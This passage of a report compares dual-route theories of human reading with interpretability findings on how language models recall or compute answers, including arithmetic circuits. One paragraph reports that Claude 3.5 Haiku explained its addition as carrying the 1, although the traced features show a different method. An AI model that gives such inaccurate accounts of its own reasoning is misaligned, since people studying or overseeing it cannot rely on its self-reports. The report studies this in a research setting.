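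Non-words provide further evidence that the rules work from left to right. Additional letters slow people down more when reading non-words than words. Rastle and Coltheart report that DRC explained 38% of the variation in reading times for one set of non-words, while two parallel models explained 0.03% and 0.10%.

### Losing one route

Brain damage can impair either route and leave the other largely intact. People with surface dyslexia can still apply the rules but have trouble recognising familiar words, so they may pronounce *yacht* to rhyme with *matched*. One such patient, KT, read non-words perfectly but correctly read only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of rare ones. People with phonological dyslexia read familiar words well, whether regular or irregular, but struggle with non-words.

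Surface dyslexia alone would be weak evidence for two routes, because irregular words might be harder than non-words, so any damage to a single system would affect them first. But this wouldn't explain why some patients lose the ability to read non-words and can still read irregular words. Psychologists call such a pair of opposite impairments a double dissociation. Some children who have trouble learning to read show the same two patterns without any brain injury.

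Coltheart's group reproduced both conditions in DRC. When they slowed down access to the store of spellings, the program pronounced irregular words, especially rare ones, as if they were regular, but still read regular words and non-words normally. When they slowed down the rules, it misread non-words but not words. *An Open-Source Implementation of the DRC Model* describes OpenDRC, a free version with a vocabulary of 7,978 words. Other researchers can damage this version in similar ways.

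### Could one network do both?

DRC's designers specified its word stores and rules in advance. In 1989, Seidenberg and McClelland instead took a connectionist approach, training a neural network on about 2,900 one-syllable words and their pronunciations. The network had no list of words and no explicit rules, only connections whose strengths changed during training, and it used the same connections for *cave* and *have*. If such a network could read both irregular words and non-words as well as people do, these abilities alone would not be evidence of two routes.

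The first network was poor at non-words. Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg (1995), in *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, attributed this to how it represented letters. Because it coded each letter together with its neighbours, it had to learn the sound of L separately for *log*, *glad* and *split*. Their new network, which had units for graphemes, learned 99.9% of its 2,998 training words. They then measured how often each network pronounced non-words as the rules predict, and compared the results with those of people in other researchers' earlier experiments.

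| Non-words | People | 1989 network | 1995 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on regular words (*hean*, from *dean*) | 93.8% | 60.5% | 94.2% |
| Based on irregular words (*heaf*, from *deaf*) | 78.3% | 53.5% | 69.8% |
| Others (*frane*) | 88.6% | 51.0% | 88.8% |

Even when the network broke the rules, its pronunciations resembled people's. Both sometimes pronounced *grook* to rhyme with *book*, as expected if they relied on similarly spelled words.

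The network might still have divided itself into one part for irregular words and another for non-words. To test this, Plaut and colleagues removed its 100 intermediate units one at a time and counted how many of 48 irregular words and 48 non-words each removal impaired. Removals that impaired more irregular words also tended to impair more non-words, with a correlation of 0.40. A clean division would have produced a negative correlation, though some units could still have specialised.

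Coltheart replies that people can also easily tell that *riddle* is a word and *biddle* is not, which is difficult for a network in which no unit stands for a particular word. Networks that process all the letters at once fail to explain the left-to-right effects. They also do not learn as children do. One had to be trained on each word 300 times, and networks of this type forget old words when trained only on new ones.

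Dyslexia was another difficulty. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, tried to reproduce KT's condition by damaging a similar network. Any damage severe enough to reduce its accuracy on rare irregular words to KT's level also made it poor at reading non-words. They succeeded only after training a network with additional input representing word meanings and then removing that input. With this support during training, the network had not fully learned to read irregular words on its own.

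But a route through meaning, which works only for known words, is a second route. Seidenberg and McClelland called their theory a dual-route model for this reason, although they built only one of the routes. The two sides therefore disagree more about how the non-lexical route works than about the number of routes. In DRC, this route applies explicit rules and misreads every irregular word, while in the connectionist models it learns from examples and can read many of them correctly.

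Hybrid models combine a lexical route with a network that learns the usual links between letters and sounds. Zorzi used one called the connectionist dual-process model, which works in parallel and did not predict the results of the follow-up experiment. In 2007, Perry, Ziegler and Zorzi published a successor, CDP+, which took its lexical route from DRC and fed graphemes into the learned network from left to right.

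### Conflict items and damage

Irregular words such as *have* are conflict items, meaning that retrieval and computation give different answers for them. Someone who reads *cave* correctly could have used either route, but someone who rhymes *have* with *cave* has probably computed the pronunciation from spelling rules.

The same logic applies to the Project Euler puzzle. When the limit is 1,000, a language model can reach 233,168 by either route, as a reader can with *cave*. When the limit is 1,030, there is probably no stored answer, as with *biddle*. To create a conflict, one could ask for the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 up to and including 1,000, which is 234,168. A model that answers 233,168 has probably recalled the answer to the familiar version, but it might have overlooked "including" and computed the wrong sum. A conflict item is therefore more convincing when no likely computational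 mistake leads to the remembered answer.

If the routes blend, both may have been active even when the answer to a conflict item is correct. A reader who pronounces *pint* correctly but slowly has probably used both. The pronunciation shows which route had more influence, and the delay is evidence that the other interfered.

Damaging part of a system tests whether an ability depends on that part. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to repeat 30,000 English words, then removed units and examined the resulting errors to see whether the networks had developed separate routes for familiar and new words on their own. The networks showed several effects known from people, but also differed from people in some ways.

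A selective impairment can be misleading if the damaged part serves both routes. Harm and Seidenberg added random noise to the part of a reading network that represents speech sounds. The network needs this part to read both words and non-words, but the noise impaired non-word reading more, so the result looked like phonological dyslexia. Such damage cannot explain every human case, because some people with phonological dyslexia process speech sounds normally.

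## Where in a language model could such a race take place?

A race needs "runners" that take time to finish, as Heathcote and Matzke (2022) put it in *Winner takes all!*. Psychologists measure that time in milliseconds. Milliseconds are a poor measure for a language model, because its speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* points out. Time could instead be measured by depth, the number of layers the input has passed through within a forward pass, or by text length, the number of tokens the model writes before its answer.

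Within a single forward pass, retrieval could compete only with latent computation, but over a longer text it could also compete with a written derivation that takes hundreds of passes.

### Layers as time

A model gives its prediction only after the last layer, but researchers can use a method called the logit lens to check what it would have predicted at an earlier layer. They take the vector from that layer and apply the step that normally turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. The method is possible because every layer writes to the same residual stream.

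Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied it to 18 language models, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. One of their tests asked for the capitals of countries and US states. For 42 of the 62 questions there was a tempting wrong answer, the largest city, such as Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. At each layer *k* they calculated how far the correct answer was ahead:

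*d*ₖ = log *p*ₖ(correct) − log *p*ₖ(wrong)

They calculated two measures from these values. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. "Change of mind" is the wrong answer's largest lead minus any lead it still has at the end. If *d* is 0.5, −1, −2, −0.5, 1 and 3 over six layers, the time to decision is layer 5 and the change of mind is 2.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind did not follow this pattern in tests of gender stereotypes and syllogisms. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the large city led in the middle layers before the capital overtook it. The large city was ahead throughout in GPT-2, the smallest model, and the capital was ahead throughout in Llama-3.1 405B, the largest.

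Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people, some of whom typed their answers while a program logged every keystroke. Measures taken across the layers helped predict people's accuracy, response times and signs of hesitation such as backspacing, beyond what the models' final probabilities predicted. Larger models were not always better at predicting people's behavior, and they were worse when the task was sorting animals into categories.

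The correct answer therefore tends to come at a later layer for questions that slow people down, which makes depth a reasonable stand-in for time. But Chicago and Springfield are both retrieved from memory, so their competition doesn't pit retrieval against computation. A change in the lead could also come from blending rather than a race, if early layers added more to one answer and later layers added more to the other. The logit lens can be misleading for early layers, whose vectors may not yet suit the final step, but Hu and colleagues found similar results with a version trained to correct for this, in the models that had one.

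### Tokens as time

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compares people's response times with the number of tokens reasoning models wrote on the same seven kinds of problem. By these measures, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. The ARC puzzles, which involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid, took the most.

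Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human response times at an average of 0.57 within a task and at 0.97 across tasks. The within-task correlation means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in how long people take over problems of the same kind. The across-task correlation is based on only seven data points.

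Question length could explain some of that, since people need longer to read a long question and a model may write more about it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and response time, and removed the influence of length from both the human and the model measures. The correlation between those two measures remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

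Critics dispute what the correlation means. Vankov and colleagues objected that models write lengthy derivations even for 2 + 2, and that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. Dujmović compared the argument to inferring a shared mechanism from similarities between a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how much work problems take, not in the algorithm that solves them. *Performative Thinking?*, a study of small models trained from scratch on derivations, describes the link between derivation length and problem difficulty as "brittle".

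Hu and Wang found that the match between two GPT-OSS models and people was almost identical at low, medium and high effort settings. However, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so it had little chance to affect the match there. Their comparisons of easy and hard sums are more informative. In 47 of 48 comparisons, models wrote more when a sum had a carry, a third number or a second digit, or required subtraction. Unlike a third number, a carry does not make the question longer. For sums written in digits, GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more when there was a carry, and people were slower too.

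Step-by-step computation should produce longer derivations for harder problems. A short derivation for a hard but familiar problem would be evidence of a race if it was short because the model retrieved the answer from memory before finishing the computation. None of these comparisons varied how often each problem appeared in the training data. A token count also gives only the latest point at which the model could have reached its answer, because it may keep writing after the answer is settled.

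Text does have one feature that a race needs, which is that it can stop early. A reasoning model ends its derivation by producing a particular token, and it could do so at any point. Suppose that at each token there is a probability *h* that the model recalls the answer and breaks off, and that the full derivation takes *n* tokens. Then

P(memory wins) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 1%, memory wins 18% of the time against a derivation of 20 tokens and 87% of the time against one of 200. As in Logan's theory, slower computation gives memory more chances to win. These figures assume that *h* is constant and that the model stops as soon as it remembers the answer.

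Depth of computation and length of text can also correlate with accuracy in opposite directions. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the layer at which the logit-lens prediction for each token in a derivation came close to its final form. They then calculated the share of tokens whose predictions settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Across eight model configurations and four sets of hard maths and science questions, this share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the number of tokens. Each correlation came from only five groups of answers, and averaging within groups tends to make correlations look stronger. The negative correlation may also arise partly because hard questions lead to both longer derivations and more mistakes.

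In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while the tokens after "+" and "=" settled late. The answer, 13, settled late when it first appeared, then earlier each time the model repeated it, when it could copy the number from the text.

### A meaning that arrives too late

Programmers use "race" in a different sense. A race condition occurs when a program runs two operations in parallel but works correctly only if they finish in a particular order. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) proposed that race conditions explain some of the mistakes language models make about context.

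Suppose a user tells a model that John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, then asks whether he can make an ATM transaction there. At first, the vector for *bank* could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. Over several layers, attention brings in information from *fishing* that settles the meaning. Meanwhile, attention also moves information from *bank* to the question's tokens. If that happens before the meaning is settled, those tokens receive the wrong sense or an ambiguous one, and the correction comes too late to affect the answer.

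The researchers tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google. Their prompts contained a clue, a yes-or-no question and up to five irrelevant sentences. Some prompts used ambiguous words, some announced that a country's capital had a new name, and others gave a clue to the gender of someone in a stereotyped profession. The model had to answer both questions in a pair correctly, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no", so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered its accuracy sharply.

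To find where in the model the context stopped affecting the answer, they blocked attention to parts of the prompt, five layers at a time. In the early layers, blocking the clue lowered accuracy and blocking the irrelevant sentences raised it. In the second half of the model, blocking either one had little effect. The logit lens showed the model's eventual answer from about layer 20, close to where blocking stopped having much effect.

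They then copied the vector for the ambiguous word from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the settled meaning was available sooner, and accuracy rose. The vector's extra processing might have explained this, so they repeated the experiment while holding the vector fixed through the layers in between, and the gain was similar. They counted a success if any of many layer combinations worked, which overstates what a single fixed intervention would achieve. But adding random noise helped far less, even though they gave it many attempts too.

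Here two processes run side by side through the layers, and their timing affects the answer. But they are two stages of one task, and the second needs the result of the first. The prompts about renamed capitals come closest to a conflict between routes, because the model has learned that the capital is Cairo while the prompt gives a different name, but reading that name from the prompt is not a calculation. In latent computation too, an intermediate result cannot help within a pass if it appears only after the layers that would have used it.

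### Two routes for copying

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from research on reading. The paper studies attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Some of these, called induction heads, help a model repeat text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and making whatever followed it more likely.

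Feucht and colleagues found that some heads copy the next token, while others copy the meaning of a whole word. A word can consist of several tokens, as the bird name *waxwing* consists of *w*, *ax* and *wing*. To find the heads that copy meaning, they wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens appeared twice. The first time, a word followed the string. The second time, the prompt ended at that word's first token. They also made a corrupted version whose first half contained different tokens, which left the model nothing to copy.

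They took a head's output just before the word in the intact prompt and transplanted it into the corrupted one. If the head carried only the next token, it should favour *w*. If it carried the whole word, it should also make *ax* more likely one step later. Its concept-copying score is the average increase in the probability of that second token:

score = average of [P(second token, with transplant) − P(second token, without)]

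The token-copying score is the corresponding increase for the next token when the text to be copied is random. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, heads with high token-copying scores tended to attend to the next token (correlation 0.63). Heads with high concept-copying scores tended to attend to the last token of the word (correlation 0.44), where models often store information about the whole word. The two scores did not correlate with each other.

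The researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's output with its average value. They gave the model lists of ten items to copy or transform.

| Task in Llama-2-7b | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Impaired | Mostly intact |
| Copying random tokens | Intact | Fails |
| Copying English words | Intact | Intact |

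The first two rows form a double dissociation like that between surface and phonological dyslexia. The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because either route can copy them. Two other models behaved similarly, but disabling the token heads of a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, gave less clear results.

Disabling 32 token heads made Llama-2-7b paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact form of the same instruction. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia. One patient with the condition, who could not use the sounds of letters, read CANARY as "parrot".

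Another transplant showed that the concept heads carry a word's meaning rather than its spelling. The researchers moved the outputs of 80 of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

The paraphrases suggest that a second route is already at work but that the token heads normally outweigh it, which sounds more like blending than a race. However, both routes copy from the prompt, rather than recalling an answer stored in training or calculating one. So neither this study nor the one on race conditions tests memory against calculation. That requires looking at how models do arithmetic.

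### Every layer runs

In Logan's race, the first process to finish ends the trial, but an ordinary forward pass runs every layer. If a remembered answer is already clear at layer 10, later layers can still strengthen or replace it. Some programs use a technique called early exit, which stops the pass once an intermediate prediction looks good enough. In those programs, a remembered answer could finish first in a fairly literal sense.

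Apart from some rescaling, a token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector, which is the sum of all the layers' outputs. So if one set of components recalls an answer and another computes it, their contributions to its logit add together, as the two routes' contributions to a phoneme do in DRC. The sum can hide interactions between components, because each layer's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

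DRC keeps running until its phonemes reach a threshold, so disagreement between the routes slows it down. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so disagreement cannot lengthen it, but it can change the final probabilities or delay the point at which one answer becomes the most probable.

In Logan's races, memory wins only some of the time because finishing times vary at random. A language model computes the same logits each time it is given the same prompt, apart from small rounding differences, and chance enters when the program picks a token. If a model gives a remembered one-token answer in 73 of 100 trials with the same prompt, the variation comes from picking the token, not from memory finishing first in 73 passes and second in the other 27. Over a long derivation, however, different token choices lead to different text, so a race between recall and writing could turn out differently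 each time.

### Why answer frequencies do not reveal a race

Someone who sees only the answers would not notice these differences. A model turns logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If *a*ᵢ is the logit of answer *i*, the probability of choosing it is

P(*i*) = exp(*a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

Suppose the remembered answer to a conflict item has a logit of 2 and the computed answer has a logit of 1. If we ignore all other answers, the model gives the remembered answer with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and the computed answer with probability 0.27.

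Suppose instead that the two answers race, each with an exponential finishing time and a rate *r*ᵢ. As in the exponential version of Logan's race, an answer's chance of winning is its share of the total rate, *r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *r*ⱼ. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) derives the same rule for any number of competitors. If each rate is *r*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ), this is the softmax formula. The race therefore also gives 0.73 and 0.27, and it matches the softmax for any number of answers and any logits. Selection can produce the same probabilities if the model picks the retrieval route 73% of the time and the computation route otherwise.

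The equivalence lets a program pick an answer by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest result. If *X* is an exponential random number with rate 1, then *X*/exp(*a*ᵢ) is a finishing time with rate exp(*a*ᵢ). Its negative logarithm is *a*ᵢ − log *X*, which is the logit plus random noise, so the answer with the shortest time is also the one with the highest noisy logit. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) surveys the uses of this method, and *FlashSampling* (2026) uses it to pick tokens in language models without calculating the softmax. *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (2016) describes the same connection using "exponential races". In a sense, such a program runs a race, but the race is between candidate tokens and starts after the last layer has finished, so the result doesn't show which route raised a token's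 logit.

Frequencies also depend on temperature, a number the program divides the logits by before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, logits of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2, and the remembered answer's share rises from 73% to 88% even though neither route has changed.

With people, response times can help to decide between models that predict the same choices. Heathcote and Matzke describe research on choices between options with several attributes, in which choices alone favoured one model, but adding response times led to another. Response times are less helpful for an exponential race, because the winning time does not indicate which runner won. They would still reveal the combined rate of all the runners, but a forward pass provides no such times.

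Answer frequencies can better distinguish a race from blending or selection if researchers can disable one route at a time. Suppose both routes lead to the correct answer and the only alternative is a wrong guess. The odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 with retrieval alone and 4 to 1 with computation alone. In a race, the two routes' rates add, so the odds with both are 13 to 1. Under blending, the logits add, so the odds multiply to 36 to 1. Under selection, accuracy must lie between the 80% of computation alone and the 90% of retrieval alone.

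| Arrangement | Correct with both routes working |
|---|---|
| Selection | 80% to 90% |
| Race | 93% |
| Blending | 97% |

These predictions hold only if disabling one route leaves the other unchanged, which can be hard to do when the routes share components. In Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found that the head with the third-highest token-copying score also put considerable attention on the ends of words, as concept heads do.

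## How does a model do a sum in its head?

A short sum is a good test of whether retrieval and computation happen in separate parts of a model, because a model could answer it either way. A large model could store the answers for all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, or it could learn a method for adding them. Researchers who traced sums through language models found neither a table of whole sums nor the method children learn at school.

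### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95 in a single forward pass. They replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of more interpretable units, called features, and traced which features activated which others. To see what a feature does when the model adds, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

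The estimate can be off by a few units, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. The model also doesn't need to carry. The schoolbook method carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 to the tens column, but a rough estimate of the whole sum already includes that 1.

Neither path could win a race, because neither has the full answer. Suppose that each path simply adds to the logits of the candidate answers, with these invented values:

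| Candidate | Rough path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The rough path alone would favour 92, and the last-digit path alone would not distinguish between 85 and 95. Together they give 95 a probability of 79% if there are no other candidates. This combines two partial results rather than blending two rival answers.

The last-digit path includes a retrieval step. The model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, and the feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in it. Unlike one of Logan's instances, which helps only with the problem it records, this entry helps with every sum that has those last digits. It is also active in text without a written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the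 journal's first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. When the model is given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but other features that respond to the multiplication lead it to answer 27.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation, and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a different process, the adjustment of its weights, taught it to add. Their method could have missed a carrying step, since it gives them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But the written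 explanation is not evidence that the model carried the 1, because the model would have written the same thing whether or not it did.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models neuron by neuron, concentrating on Llama3-8B. They replaced one component's output at a time with its output for a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where perceptrons in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of this computation.

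Each of these neurons tends to follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It helps with 226 − 68 = 158, as do neurons that respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron identifies 158, but the small contributions of many neurons add up to the right answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

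Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the rule from 95% by an average of 29 points. Accuracy fell less on problems that did not fit it. More neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a lack of rules. However, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total on the problems it got wrong.

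Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. This report classes that as latent computation because, although the rules are memorised, each applies to many problems, and the model has to combine several to reach an answer it may never have seen.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a tidier conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, versions of three of the same four models. They found that the models represent each number as a position on several circles at once. A circle with period *T* goes all the way round every *T* numbers, so the number *a* sits at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*. To add two numbers, one adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock:

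360° × *a*/*T* + 360° × *b*/*T* = 360° × (*a* + *b*)/*T*

For 36 + 59, the four circles they identified give:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and opposite each other on the circle with period 2, so these smaller circles can correct the error. The models also represent a number's size along a straight line, which stretches each circle into a helix.

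To check that the models use this structure, the researchers fitted a helix to the activations for each number. They then replaced one number's activations in a sum with the fitted version of another's. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the answer for the inserted number by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect.

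In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later perceptrons turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and they say the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

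*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Goodfire, found neurons that carry out this step in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have answered by moving round that circle.

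The researchers showed this by transplanting part of the activations at layer 18. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave a number such as 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Even when the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplant revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

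In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's perceptron, do most of the adding. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the same perceptron reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle. Each neuron pushes towards a particular point on its group's circle, and the combined push of a group points to the sum. Two neurons deal only with whether numbers are odd or even. Disabling those two moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected if the small circles correct errors on the large ones.

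The researchers had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size before steering along them changed the model's answer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, therefore calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

### Do the accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues call the representation of numbers as circles "only a partial view" of arithmetic because they found many other kinds of rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm. Yet a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 fits both accounts, since it could be a rule of thumb or part of a group that together produces a rotation around the circle with period 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit path could be that same circle, and its rough path could be the straight line or the circle with period 100. A table of one-digit sums and a rotation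 around a circle of ten give the same last digits, so they are hard to tell apart from the model's answers alone.

Some of the disagreement may also come from looking at different layers. The 28 neurons are all in layer 18, while the bag of heuristics covers the whole second half of the model. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, where it might help turn a finished result into a number token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar division in GPT-J, where earlier layers build the sum and later layers produce the answer.

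The evidence conflicts on how much of arithmetic the circles explain. For multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, a general-purpose summary of the activations restored the answer better than the fitted helix did, so these operations depended on more than the helix. Nikankin and colleagues also found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. The circles are therefore good evidence of a method for addition, but not of a general method for arithmetic.

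In all these accounts, the model computes a sum from memorized pieces. None of them rules out that the model has stored the answer to a very common sum such as 2 + 2, because most of the experiments average over many sums.

### Memorising wrong sums

Studying retrieval of a whole sum requires a sum whose stored answer differs from the computed one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) created such conflict items by training small models from scratch on partly wrong data. In one task, the models added two four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had a random answer in which every digit was wrong, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 instead of 7564. No method of addition gives 6108, so a model that answers 6108 must have memorised it. The researchers tested addition itself on 10,000 correct sums that were not in the training data.

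The model learned to add first. Partway through training, it gave the correct answer to almost all the corrupted sums, although it had only seen wrong answers to them. Later it memorised the wrong answers, and by the end it gave them for nearly all the corrupted sums while answering nearly all new sums correctly.

The researchers then used the logit lens to see whether the model still worked out the correct answer to the corrupted sums. They looked at the first digit because the rest of the answer depended on it. When they supplied the correct first digit, the model wrote the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly.

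| First digit predicted for corrupted sums | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digit | About 50% | About 0% |
| Memorised wrong digit | About 10% | About 100% |

The model was clearly adding by layer 2, but it may have completed only part of the sum, since adding the leading digits and ignoring any carry would also be right about half the time. A larger model trained from scratch on the same task also reached the correct digit in early layers and replaced it in later ones.

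Even if a model computes the answer and then discards it, the memory may not depend on the computation, because the two could run side by side. To test for dependence, Du and colleagues used a second task with a clear intermediate result. For example, if Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, then Adam's mentor has a crush on Helen. The model has to identify Drew to work this out, but it could repeat a memorised wrong answer without doing so.

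The researchers trained probes to read the intermediate person from the activations, then removed the directions the probes used until new probes found that person less than 10% of the time. This made the model worse at giving both the correct and the memorised answers. The effect on memorised answers was smaller but still substantial, especially at layer 2. Recalling the memorised wrong answers therefore relied partly on an intermediate result that a look-up table would not need.

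They also disabled the attention heads that mattered most. Disabling the heads that read the leading digits harmed correct addition much more than recall of memorised answers. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits harmed recall by a similar amount but barely affected addition. The model seems to have linked each memorised answer to many parts of the question, so losing one part weakened recall without eliminating it.

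Individual neurons show how a memorised answer can build on a calculation. Before memorisation, the neuron that mattered most for 3536 + 4028 was strongly active for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it followed much the same pattern, except that its activity for this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. The researchers call such exceptions "outlier heuristics". Restoring the perceptrons' activations from before memorisation largely removed the memorised answers but hardly affected new sums.

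If depth stands in for time, the computed answer appeared first and the memorised one later replaced it. This could not happen in Logan's race, where the first process to finish wins. Interfering with the computation also weakened the memorised answer instead of making it more likely to win.

The order of learning may matter, though. These models learned the rule before they memorised the exceptions, so they had a working method to build on. Du and colleagues point out that networks sometimes memorise their training data first and learn the rule much later. A large model may also store an answer that it cannot compute in one forward pass, possibly including 233,168 in the Project Euler puzzle, and such a memory cannot be a correction to a finished calculation.

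### Can recall and reasoning be separated?

Other researchers have reported that some parts of models serve recall and others serve reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model from Alibaba, 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They then disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active for one kind of question than the other.

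| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

This is a double dissociation, but a weak one. A drop of 15% on 30 questions is four or five questions, and most of each ability remained. The layer results also don't fit the paper's claim that early layers handle recall and late ones handle reasoning. The layers that specialised most consistently in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those for recall included 17, 19 and 25.

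The questions are also a problem. One reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer without reasoning, by remembering where Paris is or by copying the only continent in the question.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the activations instead of a set of components. At each layer, they averaged the activations for questions that call for reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that call for memory:

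*r* = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(memory questions)

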